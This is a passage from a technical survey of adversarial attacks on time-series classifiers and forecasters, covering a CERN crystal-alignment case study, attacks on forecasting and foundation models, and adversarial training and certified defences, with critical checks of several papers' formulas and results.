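| LSTM outlier detector | 0.309 | 0.143 | 0.213 | 0.118 |

PGD is the easiest attack to notice in every test. HopSkipJump has a better coefficient than Carlini and Wagner's attack, but three of the four detectors rank them in the opposite order. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around each point, even ranks Carlini and Wagner's attack as better hidden than TSFool. Claims that one attack is more realistic than another are therefore safer when the difference is as large as that between PGD and the other attacks.

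Even two statistics in the same detector can rank attacks in opposite orders. Kim and colleagues measured sample entropy and a detrended fluctuation statistic on one series before and after several attacks. SparseFool, which changes very few points but by any amount, altered four values and left the sample entropy at 0.08, while BIM raised it to 0.30. The detrended fluctuation statistic rose from 0.08 to 0.12 for SparseFool and to 0.11 for BIM. A few isolated spikes barely change sample entropy, but a large spike shifts the running total used in fluctuation analysis.

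Smoothness statistics also favour some attacks over others. A test that penalises roughness would give worse scores to the high-frequency perturbations of Gu and colleagues. The variance that Chen and colleagues use is zero for any straight slope, so a steady drift would get a perfect score no matter how far it moved the signal from its normal level.

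## Case studies of a particle-accelerator classifier and of live forecasting

At CERN, Fink and colleagues used sensor noise, rather than judges or detectors, to decide how large a realistic change could be. Their classifier helps align crystals in the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that carries beams of particles. Some particles stray from the beam and can damage equipment or suddenly heat a superconducting magnet. Bent crystals, in use since 2023, steer these particles into an absorber, but only when each crystal is at almost exactly the right angle.

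To find that angle, operators rotate the crystal while one monitor beside it and another at the absorber record beam losses. When the crystal begins to catch particles (channeling), losses beside it usually fall and losses at the absorber rise to a sharp peak.

### The classifier and its input

A convolutional network labels the signal during the scan as "channeling", "no channeling" or "partial well", a weaker trapping effect at an angle that operators do not want. Experts labelled the 1,689 examples in its dataset. After each new reading, the network receives a window of the most recent readings from both monitors. Operators then look for the right region on the resulting curve of class probabilities.

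Before a window reaches the network, the software z-normalises each channel separately and adds zeros at the front until the window is 630 values long. For example, a channel with readings (3, 5, 5, 3) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so its normalised values are (−1, 1, 1, −1). A network that expected six values would receive (0, 0, −1, 1, 1, −1).

### Noise that both monitors share

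Each monitor's electronics add their own noise, while fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once. Fink and colleagues therefore split the perturbation at time step t in channel c into two parts:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \varepsilon^{\text{com}}_c\, u^{\text{com}}_t + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}}_c\, u^{\text{ind}}_{t,c}, \qquad \text{with every } u \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

The first u has no channel index, so both channels receive the same pattern, scaled to each channel's size. In the main tests, the budgets were 0.10 for the shared part and 0.02 for the separate part, measured in standard deviations of the channel within that window. Each reading can therefore move by at most 0.12 standard deviations.

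A plain box constraint of 0.12 would also let one channel rise by 0.12 while the other fell by 0.12, a difference of 0.24. The formula limits this difference to 0.04, so the allowed pairs of changes at each time step cover about 31% of the box's area.

The researchers chose the budgets after analysing the noise in ordinary beam-loss recordings and call these budgets a conservative upper bound, but the paper does not give the noise measurements. Because the budgets scale with each window's standard deviation, a window with a tall peak gets a larger noise allowance than a flat one, although the electronics should be no noisier during a peak.

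The formula does not link one time step to the next, so the shared part can jump between its limits at every reading. Real noise would almost never line up with the gradient over hundreds of readings. The attack therefore measures the worst case within the noise limits, not how often noise would fool the classifier.

### Moving the attack back to the raw signal

The four readings illustrate the earlier proof that a box around normalised values contains impossible inputs. Adding 0.1 to each normalised value gives (−0.9, 1.1, 1.1, −0.9), which has a mean of 0.1 instead of 0. Normalising again restores (−1, 1, 1, −1), removing the perturbation and anything the attack gained from it.

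Changing one raw reading changes all the normalised values. For example, raising the last reading from 3 to 3.1 gives (−1.051, 0.999, 0.999, −0.948). An attack that changes the zeros at the front alters numbers that no monitor recorded.

Fink and colleagues' solution is a wrapper, an extra layer in front of the network that takes u as its input. The layer computes

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(x)\,\big(\varepsilon^{\text{com}} u^{\text{com}} + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}} u^{\text{ind}}\big), \qquad z = m \cdot \frac{\hat{x} - \mu(\hat{x})}{\sigma(\hat{x})},$$

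where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel, and m is 0 on the padding and 1 elsewhere. The network then receives z. Gradients can pass back through the normalisation to u, so PGD only has to clip u to between −1 and 1. This is a change of variables, like the tanh method for keeping pixels in range. It also lets Foolbox and ART, two standard attack libraries, run without modification.

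Without an attack, the network correctly classified 93.9% of the 296 test windows. The next table gives the percentage of windows whose predicted label the attack failed to change. The researchers recorded this percentage first as the library reported it, then again after running each result through the real software and checking it against the noise limits.

| What the attack took into account | Library | As reported (%) | After checking (%) |
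|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise, normalisation and padding | Foolbox | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Shared noise, normalisation and padding | ART | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| As above, but with the original mean and standard deviation | ART | 77.7 | 86.8 |
| As above, but with the padding open to attack | ART | 71.6 | 91.9 |
| Plain box, with normalisation and padding | Foolbox | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Plain box on the normalised values | Foolbox | 9.5 | 76.7 |

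Most successes of an attack on the normalised values disappeared in the check. Before the check, the attack seemed to leave only 9.5% of windows robust, about 70 percentage points below the figure for the full noise model.

Ignoring the preprocessing can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. When ART could change the padding, the attack relied on changes that did not survive the check, so only 8.1% of windows still had a changed label afterwards, compared with 16.2% for the full wrapper.

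The plain box with normalisation and padding gave 66.9% even after the check, compared with 79.4% for the full noise model. According to the paper, the check covered the padding and each channel's limit, so perturbations that pushed the two channels in opposite directions probably passed it. If so, the shared-noise rule accounts for most of the 12.5-point difference.

With the same PGD settings, the Foolbox library changed the labels of 13 more windows than the ART library did. Both results are upper bounds on robustness, so the lower one, from Foolbox, is closer to the true value.

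### What fine-tuning changed

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on PGD examples that they generated as it trained. The table shows the percentage of windows on which the attack failed before and after fine-tuning.

| Shared and separate budgets | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (accuracy) | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4 | 86.2 |
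| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2 | 57.8 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 18.6%, which is the gain of 18.6 percentage points in the last row, at twice the budget that the noise analysis supports. At the supported budget, the gain was 6.8 points, or 20 windows. Accuracy without an attack rose by only one window, so fine-tuning did no visible harm on clean data, but there is little reason to think it helped.

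### A perturbation that lasts through several windows

Operators follow the trend across a scan, so a wrong label on one window may not mislead them. Fink and colleagues therefore looked for perturbations that keep the label wrong as the window advances. Consecutive windows share all but one reading, and a perturbed reading must keep the same value in every window that contains it.

Once the classifier has mislabeled one window, an attacker who wants to extend the error can change only the newest reading. It is generally hard to prove that no permitted change would work, but here the attacker controls just two numbers, one per channel, so testing a fine grid of values would come close to showing whether any change would.

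The researchers instead optimised one perturbation for windows 190 to 205 of a single recording. The label in those windows changed smoothly from "channeling" to "partial well", and the rest of the curve stayed much the same. An operator could miss the right angle and waste beam time repeating the scan. Operators usually align crystals with low-intensity beams, which limits the danger.

This experiment shows that such perturbations can exist, but not how common they are. Fink and colleagues chose a recording that contains all three classes, judged the result from a plot, and did not compare it with random noise of the same size. This network should show some persistence, because it applies the same filters at every position and averages the results. Advancing the window by one reading changes that average only slightly.

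### One value for each reading

Forecasters use overlapping windows too. If a window holds 96 hourly readings and advances one hour at a time, each reading appears in 96 windows. An attack that treats every window separately might raise a given noon reading by 10% in one window and lower it by 10% in the next. Nobody could do this by tampering with a meter or a stored record, because the record contains only one value for that hour.

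Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require one perturbation per time step, of at most 10% of the reading. To find it, they add up the gradients from every window that contains the reading:

$$g_t = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{window } i \text{ contains } t} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_t}.$$

Suppose the noon reading appears in three windows, with gradients of +3, −1 and −1. The sum is +1, so the attack raises the reading in all three, which worsens the first forecast more than it improves the other two. The attack repeats this calculation ten times with momentum, clipping each change to the 10% limit.

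One example shows how much the rule costs an attacker. The forecaster is TimesNet, a convolutional network, and the data are road occupancy readings.

| Attack on TimesNet | Increase in mean squared error (%) |
|---|---|
| FGSM, with separate values in each window | 85.9 |
| FGSM, with one of those values picked at random for each time step | 3.8 |
| Summed gradients, with one value for each time step | 15.5 |

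Most of the damage from ordinary FGSM therefore depended on giving the same reading contradictory values.

Across four forecasters, the summed-gradient attack raised the error by 10.9% on data from electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The best of eight other attacks raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%. However, Su and colleagues adapted those attacks by picking values at random from the overlapping windows, which discards much of what they had computed. Averaging the values would have given a better comparison.

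The attack also transferred better than the alternatives to forecasters it had not been built for, although the effects were small. On road traffic data, it raised their error by 2.1% on average, compared with 0.6% for the best alternative.

This method cannot run live because choosing one perturbation can require data from 191 steps later. The last window that contains a given reading ends 95 steps after it, and the attack compares that window's forecast with the next 96 true values. The method suits someone editing archived data. The rule also allows neighbouring readings to move in opposite directions, which can produce a sawtooth pattern.

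### Attacking as the data arrive

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, describe the trade-off that a live attacker faces. At the start of a recording, the attacker can still change everything but has no readings to go on. By the end, they have all the readings but can no longer change any. If computing and sending a perturbation takes d steps, the change at time t can depend only on

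$$r_t = g(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{t-d-1}).$$

Ordinary PGD breaks this rule because it uses the whole series, including future values, to choose each change. Gong and colleagues first run an ordinary attack on complete recordings of voice commands, then train a recurrent network to imitate the resulting perturbations using only past values.

The approach relies on predicting future readings from past ones, so a smooth series helps the attacker. In the autoregressive series with a correlation of 0.99 between consecutive readings, one reading explains 98% of the variance of the next reading and 82% of the variance of the reading ten steps later.

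*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks one-step forecasts of household electricity use. The forecasting system stores only a buffer of recent readings, and the attacker has full access to the model. The attack changes the input at fewer than 10% of time steps. It picks steps where the model's prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next value with a set probability, is wider than about 90% of recent intervals.

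A wide interval normally means that the model is unsure, but the paper describes it as a sign of confidence. The attack therefore targets uncertain forecasts, many of them during peaks in demand.

On the steps INTARG attacked, forecast error was up to 2.17 times that under a non-selective attack on one dataset, and up to 2.42 times on data from 25 Texas homes. Uncertain forecasts tend to have larger errors even without an attack, and the paper gives no unattacked error for the same steps. The FGSM results on the Texas data suggest that this matters a great deal. The table shows root mean squared error on data scaled to between 0 and 1.

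| Budget ε | INTARG | Non-selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

Both columns rise almost linearly with the budget, and extending them back to a budget of zero gives errors of about 0.22 and 0.07. This rough extrapolation suggests that most of INTARG's advantage could come from selecting steps that were already hard to predict.

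Changes at the selected steps seem harder to detect. On the other dataset, with FGSM and ε = 0.05, a detector's F1 score was 0.369 for the non-selective attack and 0.165 for INTARG. A change is probably harder to notice when demand is already irregular.

### Leaving the target series untouched

Some attackers cannot change the series whose forecast they want to distort. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) give the example of an attacker who wants to distort the forecast of one stock's price. Instead of trading that stock, the attacker trades a few others whose prices the forecaster also uses.

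The attacker must leave the target's history unchanged, may change at most κ other series, and may not move any value by more than η. The simpler of two attacks runs PGD with a box of size η, keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest total changes, and resets the rest.

Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepVAR, which forecasts ten series together. They measured weighted quantile loss, which scores a range of predicted values against the actual one. On electricity data, changing one of the nine other series raised the average loss from 0.285 to 0.341, or 20%. Changing five roughly doubled it, to 0.577. On road traffic data, changing one or three series did not increase the loss, and changing five raised it by 21%.

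The 20% increase is uncertain because the paper lists spreads of ±0.17 and ±0.21 around the two averages. The limit η was also very loose. It was half the largest value in the input, so if the largest reading is 100 kilowatts, a reading of 10 could become 60. Related series often rise and fall together, so an operator might notice that one had changed without the others, much as they might notice a mismatch between meters on a branching pipe.

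The paper's other attack learns how to choose at random which series to change, and it was usually stronger on the electricity data. With κ = 5, it raised the loss by about 214%. However, the two attacks were not under quite the same constraint, because this one only has to keep the average number of changed series at or below κ and can sometimes change more.

An attacker also needs to know how the forecaster relates the series to each other. In one test, the researchers altered the fifth series to distort the forecast of the first. A perturbation built with DeepVAR raised the loss from 0.288 to 0.390, while one built with a model that forecasts each series separately raised it only to 0.322.

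### Forecasters trained on many kinds of data

A time-series foundation model learns from data in many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including solar power, weather, sales and births. Their constraint limits both the number of changed readings and the size of each change:

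$$\|\delta\|_0 \le rL, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{Var}(x).$$

L is the length of the input (128 readings in the main tests), and r is the share of those readings that the attacker may change. Both r and ε ranged from 0.25 to 1. The constraint does not require the perturbed series to be smooth, and the study did not test whether the series looked real.

Scaling the perturbation limit by the variance makes its size relative to the data depend on the units. A series with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts has a variance of 100, so ε = 0.25 allows changes of 25 kilowatts, or 2.5 standard deviations. In megawatts, the same series has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001, so the limit falls to 0.0025 standard deviations. If the series has a standard deviation of 1, the limits run from 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, well above the 0.1 common in classification.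 Comparisons between models on the same dataset are therefore more reliable than comparisons between datasets.

The table compares PGD with the black-box attack SimBA. It shows the lowest and highest average increase in error across the eight datasets, where 1 means the error doubled.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
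| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was among the most accurate models on clean data but by far the most vulnerable to PGD, which increased its errors up to about 50-fold. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert readings into discrete categories, which prevents ordinary gradient attacks.

SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, even though SimBA has no access to the model's gradients. TimeMoE's apparent robustness to PGD therefore probably reflects a weak search by PGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's gating, which sends each input through only some parts of the network, disrupts the gradients that PGD uses.

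Giving the models more history improved their normal forecasts but made the attacks more damaging. When PGD could change half the readings, extending the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the error more than sevenfold, while the √d argument predicts only a doubling. But in a smaller test of one model, Su and colleagues found that the error under attack fell as the input grew from 48 to 120 readings.

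The attacks could also steer a forecast towards a chosen shape. Scaling a whole forecast or making it drift was easier than shifting only part of it. For TimesFM, PGD closed about 78% of the gap to a target forecast with a slight steady drift, but 29% when the target differed only in the last quarter of the forecast.

The latest readings had the most influence on the forecast, as in the attacks on human-motion forecasters. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose those by default when the attacker could change only some of the readings. A live attacker might be able to change the readings as they arrive, but PGD computed all the changes together, after the last reading was known.

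## Defences trained or certified under different constraints

Adversarial training makes an attack part of the training process. The attack perturbs the training examples, and the model learns to label the perturbed versions correctly. For model weights θ and a set 𝒮 of allowed perturbations, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

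The inner maximisation is the attack, usually a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. The set of allowed perturbations, 𝒮, determines which perturbations the model is trained to resist. At CERN, for example, 𝒮 was a model of the sensor noise, and fine-tuning raised robustness to that noise by 6.8 percentage points at the supported budget.

### When the set contains the wrong labels

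The formula gives x + δ the same label as x, even if a real signal of that shape belongs to another class. In most of Belkhouja and Doppa's datasets, some series from different classes lie inside each other's boxes, so training assigns both labels to each of them. If the boxes were half as wide, both would still contain the midpoint between the two series. The conflict comes from the overlap, not from adversarial training itself. Diao and colleagues cite a proof that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier can resist every perturbation up to size r without losing accuracy.

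When Belkhouja and Doppa trained on examples from FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy on clean series generally fell, most of all with FGSM. Training on examples from their own attack, TSA-STAT, which limits summary statistics, did not lower it. One network's accuracy rose from 90% to 97% on a simulated dataset, and another's rose from 83% to 96% on the chlorine data. Wrong labels could plausibly explain the difference, but the paper does not report how many training examples had crossed into another class.

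### Budgets that vary between inputs

An ordinary box constraint gives every time step the same ε. In *ASAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that this suits images better than time series. Treating all pixels alike is roughly reasonable because a convolutional network responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, but a forecast usually depends more on recent values than on old ones.

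Their method, adaptively scaled adversarial training (ASAT), gives each input value a scale αᵢ of at most 1 and requires

$$\Big(\sum_i \Big|\frac{\delta_i}{\alpha_i}\Big|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \frac{|x_i|}{|g_i|},$$

where g is the loss gradient at the original input. In the ℓ∞ case, each value may move by at most αᵢε. If two inputs have the same size and gradients of 4 and 1, their scales are 0.25 and 1. With ε = 0.1, they can move by 0.025 and 0.1, and either move raises the loss by about 0.1. This balance should stop the model from relying too heavily on a few inputs. It does not make the perturbations realistic, because neighbouring values can still move in opposite directions.

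The experiments forecast trading volumes for 500 Tokyo stocks from 160 past prices and volumes. The table shows the mean squared error on unperturbed data, averaged over five runs.

| Forecaster and data | No adversarial training | Ordinary adversarial training | ASAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hourly | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Linear, five-minute | 0.808 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| LSTM, hourly | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.220 |
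| LSTM, five-minute | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Transformer, hourly | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Transformer, five-minute | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.626 |

ASAT had the lowest error in every row, but only the transformer improved much over ordinary adversarial training. Part of that gain came from averaging the loss over the original input and every step of the attack. Without the averaging, the transformer's errors were 0.206 and 0.637, so the new budget accounts for most of the gain. Ordinary adversarial training raised the error in only one row, so an unscaled budget does not always reduce accuracy, though the researchers had searched for a value of ε that gave accurate forecasts.

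### Training on and off the motion manifold

In their follow-up to BASAR, Diao and colleagues train skeleton classifiers on a mixture of clean motions, adversarial motions on the manifold and adversarial motions off it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_c L_c + \mu_{\text{on}} L_{\text{on}} + \mu_{\text{off}} L_{\text{off}}\big], \qquad \mu_c + \mu_{\text{on}} + \mu_{\text{off}} = 1.$$

Mixed manifold-based adversarial training (MMAT) uses both on-manifold motions, which are expected to act like extra real data and improve accuracy, and off-manifold motions, which are expected to improve robustness.

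One version generates the motions with SMART, a gradient attack on skeletons that penalises perceptible changes in movement. It keeps the penalty for "on-manifold" motions and removes it for "off-manifold" ones, so neither kind has to preserve bone lengths exactly. The table compares this version with standard training and TRADES, an adversarial training method from image research. It gives percentage accuracy on HDM05 before and after 200 steps of SMART.

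| Classifier | Standard, clean | TRADES, clean | MMAT, clean | Standard, attacked | TRADES, attacked | MMAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 87.2 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 0.6 | 65.8 | 62.3 |
| MS-G3D | 94.4 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 1.5 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| SGN | 94.1 | 91.2 | 93.9 | 22.6 | 36.5 | 48.4 |
| FR-HEAD | 93.4 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 4.9 | 76.3 | 75.9 |

MMAT's clean accuracy was at most 0.6 points below that of standard training and higher than that of TRADES on every classifier. Its robust accuracy was clearly higher than that of TRADES only for SGN. Training and testing with the same attack could favour MMAT, but CIASA, a different gradient attack, gave similar results.

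The version that generates its motions with BASAR had even higher clean accuracy, at 91.2% for ST-GCN and 95.9% for MS-G3D. Its robustness figures are hard to believe. For ST-GCN, robust accuracy was 47.5% after 50 steps of SMART and 92.6% after 200, although a longer attack should do at least as much damage. The 92.6% is also higher than the model's clean accuracy.

### Certificates and randomised smoothing

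A model that resists one attack may fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's output for a given input.

Randomised smoothing produces such proofs for almost any model. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small perturbation barely moves this cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot change many of the votes. If a share p of the copies receives the winning label, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

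$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a 96-value heartbeat, this covers raising every value by 0.065.

The corners of a budget box with ε = 0.1 are further away, at 0.1 × √96 = 0.98, so certifying the whole box would require about 97.5% of the copies to agree. For a series of 24 values, 84% would be enough, so short series are easier to certify within a given box. In practice, p is estimated from a limited number of copies, so the proof holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

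Smoothing works with any calculation that comes after the noise, so adding noise to the raw readings would allow a certificate to cover z-normalisation, which many other proof tools handle badly. But the model then has to recognise noisy series, and the noise can hide small features.

### The TSA-STAT certificate

Belkhouja and Doppa aim to certify every series whose summary statistics stay close to the original's. They start with the mean of each channel. Their algorithm classifies copies with two kinds of Gaussian noise, one with mean zero and one with a constant offset. If the most common label is the same for both, the radius δ for the mean is

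$$\delta^2 = \max_{\alpha \ne 1} \frac{2}{\alpha S}\left(-\ln\left(1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2\left(\frac{p_1^{1-\alpha} + p_2^{1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)\right).$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common labels, and S is the sum of all entries in the noise's covariance matrix. Limits for the other statistics follow from δ.

The formula appears to be wrong because the proof uses the covariance matrix where the standard expression for the divergence between two Gaussians uses its inverse. Converting a signal from millivolts to microvolts multiplies the readings and the noise by 1,000, so the radius should also grow 1,000-fold, but the printed formula makes it 1,000 times smaller. Belkhouja and Doppa repeat the formula in a shorter version from 2023.

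The stated set is also too large. Every z-normalised series has a mean of 0, so a classifier that kept the same label for every series with a mean close to the original's would have to give all of them the same label. The proof considers only constant offsets to whole channels. If the formula were corrected, the proof could support a guarantee against those offsets for a smoothed classifier, but not against a sawtooth, which leaves the mean unchanged.

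On accelerometer recordings of human activities, the paper reports 83% accuracy at radius 0 and a radius of at least 1 for about 28% of the data. On a second activity dataset, training on TSA-STAT examples raised the corresponding figures by 20 points at radius 0 and 10 points at radius 1. These numbers are not guarantees, given the problems with the proof.

### Wasserstein smoothing

Wang and colleagues tested a certified defence, Wasserstein smoothing, against their Wasserstein attack on heartbeat series. The defence, which they adapted from images, covers every series within a given Wasserstein distance of the original. It adds noise to the flow of mass between positions instead of to the values themselves. The Wasserstein distance becomes an ℓ1 norm on these flows, so an existing ℓ1 certificate gives the certified radius.

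They report some gain in accuracy, but say that the defence is still limited in many cases and that time series need a stronger one. The shape of the Wasserstein ball may be part of the difficulty. For a series of 100 values, a ball of radius 5 includes a sawtooth of ±0.1 but a constant shift of only about 0.001, so a defence certified against even that small shift must also withstand much larger jitter.

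### The dynamic time warping certificate

Liu and colleagues derived a certificate for anomaly detectors that covers every series within a DTW distance e of the original. They smoothed the detector by taking the median anomaly score of 1,000 noisy copies of the input, which gives an ℓ2 radius r.

To convert r into a DTW distance, they draw an envelope around the series. At each time step, it runs from the lowest to the highest value within a few steps on either side. Time shifts of up to that many steps cannot take a value outside the envelope, so the part of a perturbed series that lies outside sets a minimum for its DTW distance. Let R be the ℓ2 norm of the largest perturbation that fits inside the envelope, and M its largest change at any one time step. The published radius is

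$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \quad \text{if } r > R, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This formula overstates the radius. Its proof assumes that the closest series outside the ℓ2 ball leaves the envelope at a single time step. Spreading the excess over all the steps gives a smaller distance, and the correct result is e = r − R.

For example, for a series of 50 values that rises by 0.1 at each step, with shifts of one step allowed, R is 0.71 and M is 0.1. With r = 1.06, the published formula gives a DTW radius of e = 0.70. Raising every value by 0.15 produces a series within that radius, at a DTW distance of 0.41, but its ℓ2 distance is 1.061, just outside the certified ℓ2 ball. The corrected radius of 0.35 excludes this series. The correction makes the radii smaller but does not change which inputs have one.

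The table shows five of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, with σ = 0.5. The F1 scores are inflated because detecting any point in an anomaly counts as detecting all of it.

| Detector and data | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Average published radius | Inputs with a radius above 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUTA, UCR-1 | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69.4 |
| COUTA, Mars rover | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 55.9 |
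| DeepSVDDTS, servers | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.255 | 93.9 |
| TimesNet, water | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.120 | 99.1 |
| COUTA, credit cards | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9 |

Smoothing raised the F1 score in 13 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in 11. The credit-card result has one of the highest certified shares, but its F1 score matches that of a detector that flags every transaction, which is easy to certify because its answer never changes.

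Shorter windows were easier to certify. On the server data, 93% of windows with 10 time steps had a radius above zero, compared with 41% of windows with 200. More noise increased the radii, but too much reduced accuracy. On UCR-1, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increased the average radius from 0.177 to 0.541 and lowered F1 from 0.949 to 0.821.

Some of the published radii are too large for the stated settings. With 1,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, r cannot exceed about 1.23, and e is never larger than r, but the paper reports a radius as large as 2.35.

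### Whether protection carries over

A valid certificate covers any attack that stays inside the certified set. A certificate for a box therefore covers smoothed or projected perturbations that fit in the box, but not a delay that takes the series outside it. Adversarial training gives no such assurance, so researchers have to test whether it also protects against attacks under other constraints.

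Zhang and colleagues attacked their forecasters with ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. On the five-minute data, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 raised the transformer's error by 0.000068 without adversarial training, 0.000053 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.000046 with ASAT. Training on the rescaled budget therefore protected against the ordinary budget, although the attack was almost harmless even to the undefended model. Plots for larger budgets show a similar pattern. The paper does not test rescaled attacks on a model with ordinary adversarial training.

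Diao and colleagues used BASAR without its projection step to attack skeleton classifiers trained on different mixtures of BASAR motions. The table shows the average distance the attack had to move the joints, so higher numbers mean more robustness.

| Adversarial motions in training | ST-GCN | MS-G3D | SGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7.93 |
| On-manifold only | 0.76 | 2.33 | 14.85 |
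| Off-manifold only | 1.28 | 4.53 | 10.97 |
| Both | 2.07 | 4.09 | 11.84 |

Training only on projected motions made all three classifiers harder to fool with unprojected ones, and for SGN it worked better than training on off-manifold motions. Diao and colleagues did not attack the defended classifiers with projected BASAR motions. In the closest test, training on SMART motions made without the perceptual penalty also protected classifiers against standard SMART, which includes it. After 200 steps, these classifiers kept accuracies of 62.8%, 83.9% and 39.2%, compared with 64.3%, 79.8% and 29.4% for those trained on penalised motions.

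The same study tested randomised smoothing, whose usual certificate covers an ℓ2 ball. The smoothed ST-GCN classified 64.6% of motions correctly after 50 steps of SMART but only 14.3% after 200 steps. This would contradict the certificate only if the attacked motions were inside the certified ball.

Box training did little to stop TSA-STAT, whose high success rates on the two human-movement datasets include tests on classifiers trained with FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner examples. But TSA-STAT does not limit the size of its changes, so it may have succeeded by making larger ones. Belkhouja and Doppa report only that classifiers trained on TSA-STAT examples resisted an earlier attack that uses a small network to imitate the classifier. That attack often finds no adversarial example even for an undefended model. They did not test these classifiers against FGSM or PGD.

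Liu and colleagues compared ordinary smoothing with their own method under a DTW attack with a budget of 1.0. The table shows F1 scores for the COUTA detector.

| Data | No defence | ℓp-certified | DTW-certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

They conclude that a guarantee in terms of DTW is essential for an effective defence. But the DTW formula only calculates a radius after the smoothed detector has made its decision, so the higher scores must come from other differences, such as using a median or removing some of the noise before detection. The attack may also have been weak against smoothed detectors, since the DTW-certified detector scored 0.948 on UCR-1 under attack and 0.949 without one.

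None of these papers tests a box-trained classifier against smoothed perturbations, or a DTW-certified detector against an ordinary box attack. The detector's certificate partly covers the second case. With the corrected radius, the DTW ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius r, where the detector's guarantee holds, so the guarantee also covers any box whose corners are within r of the original series.
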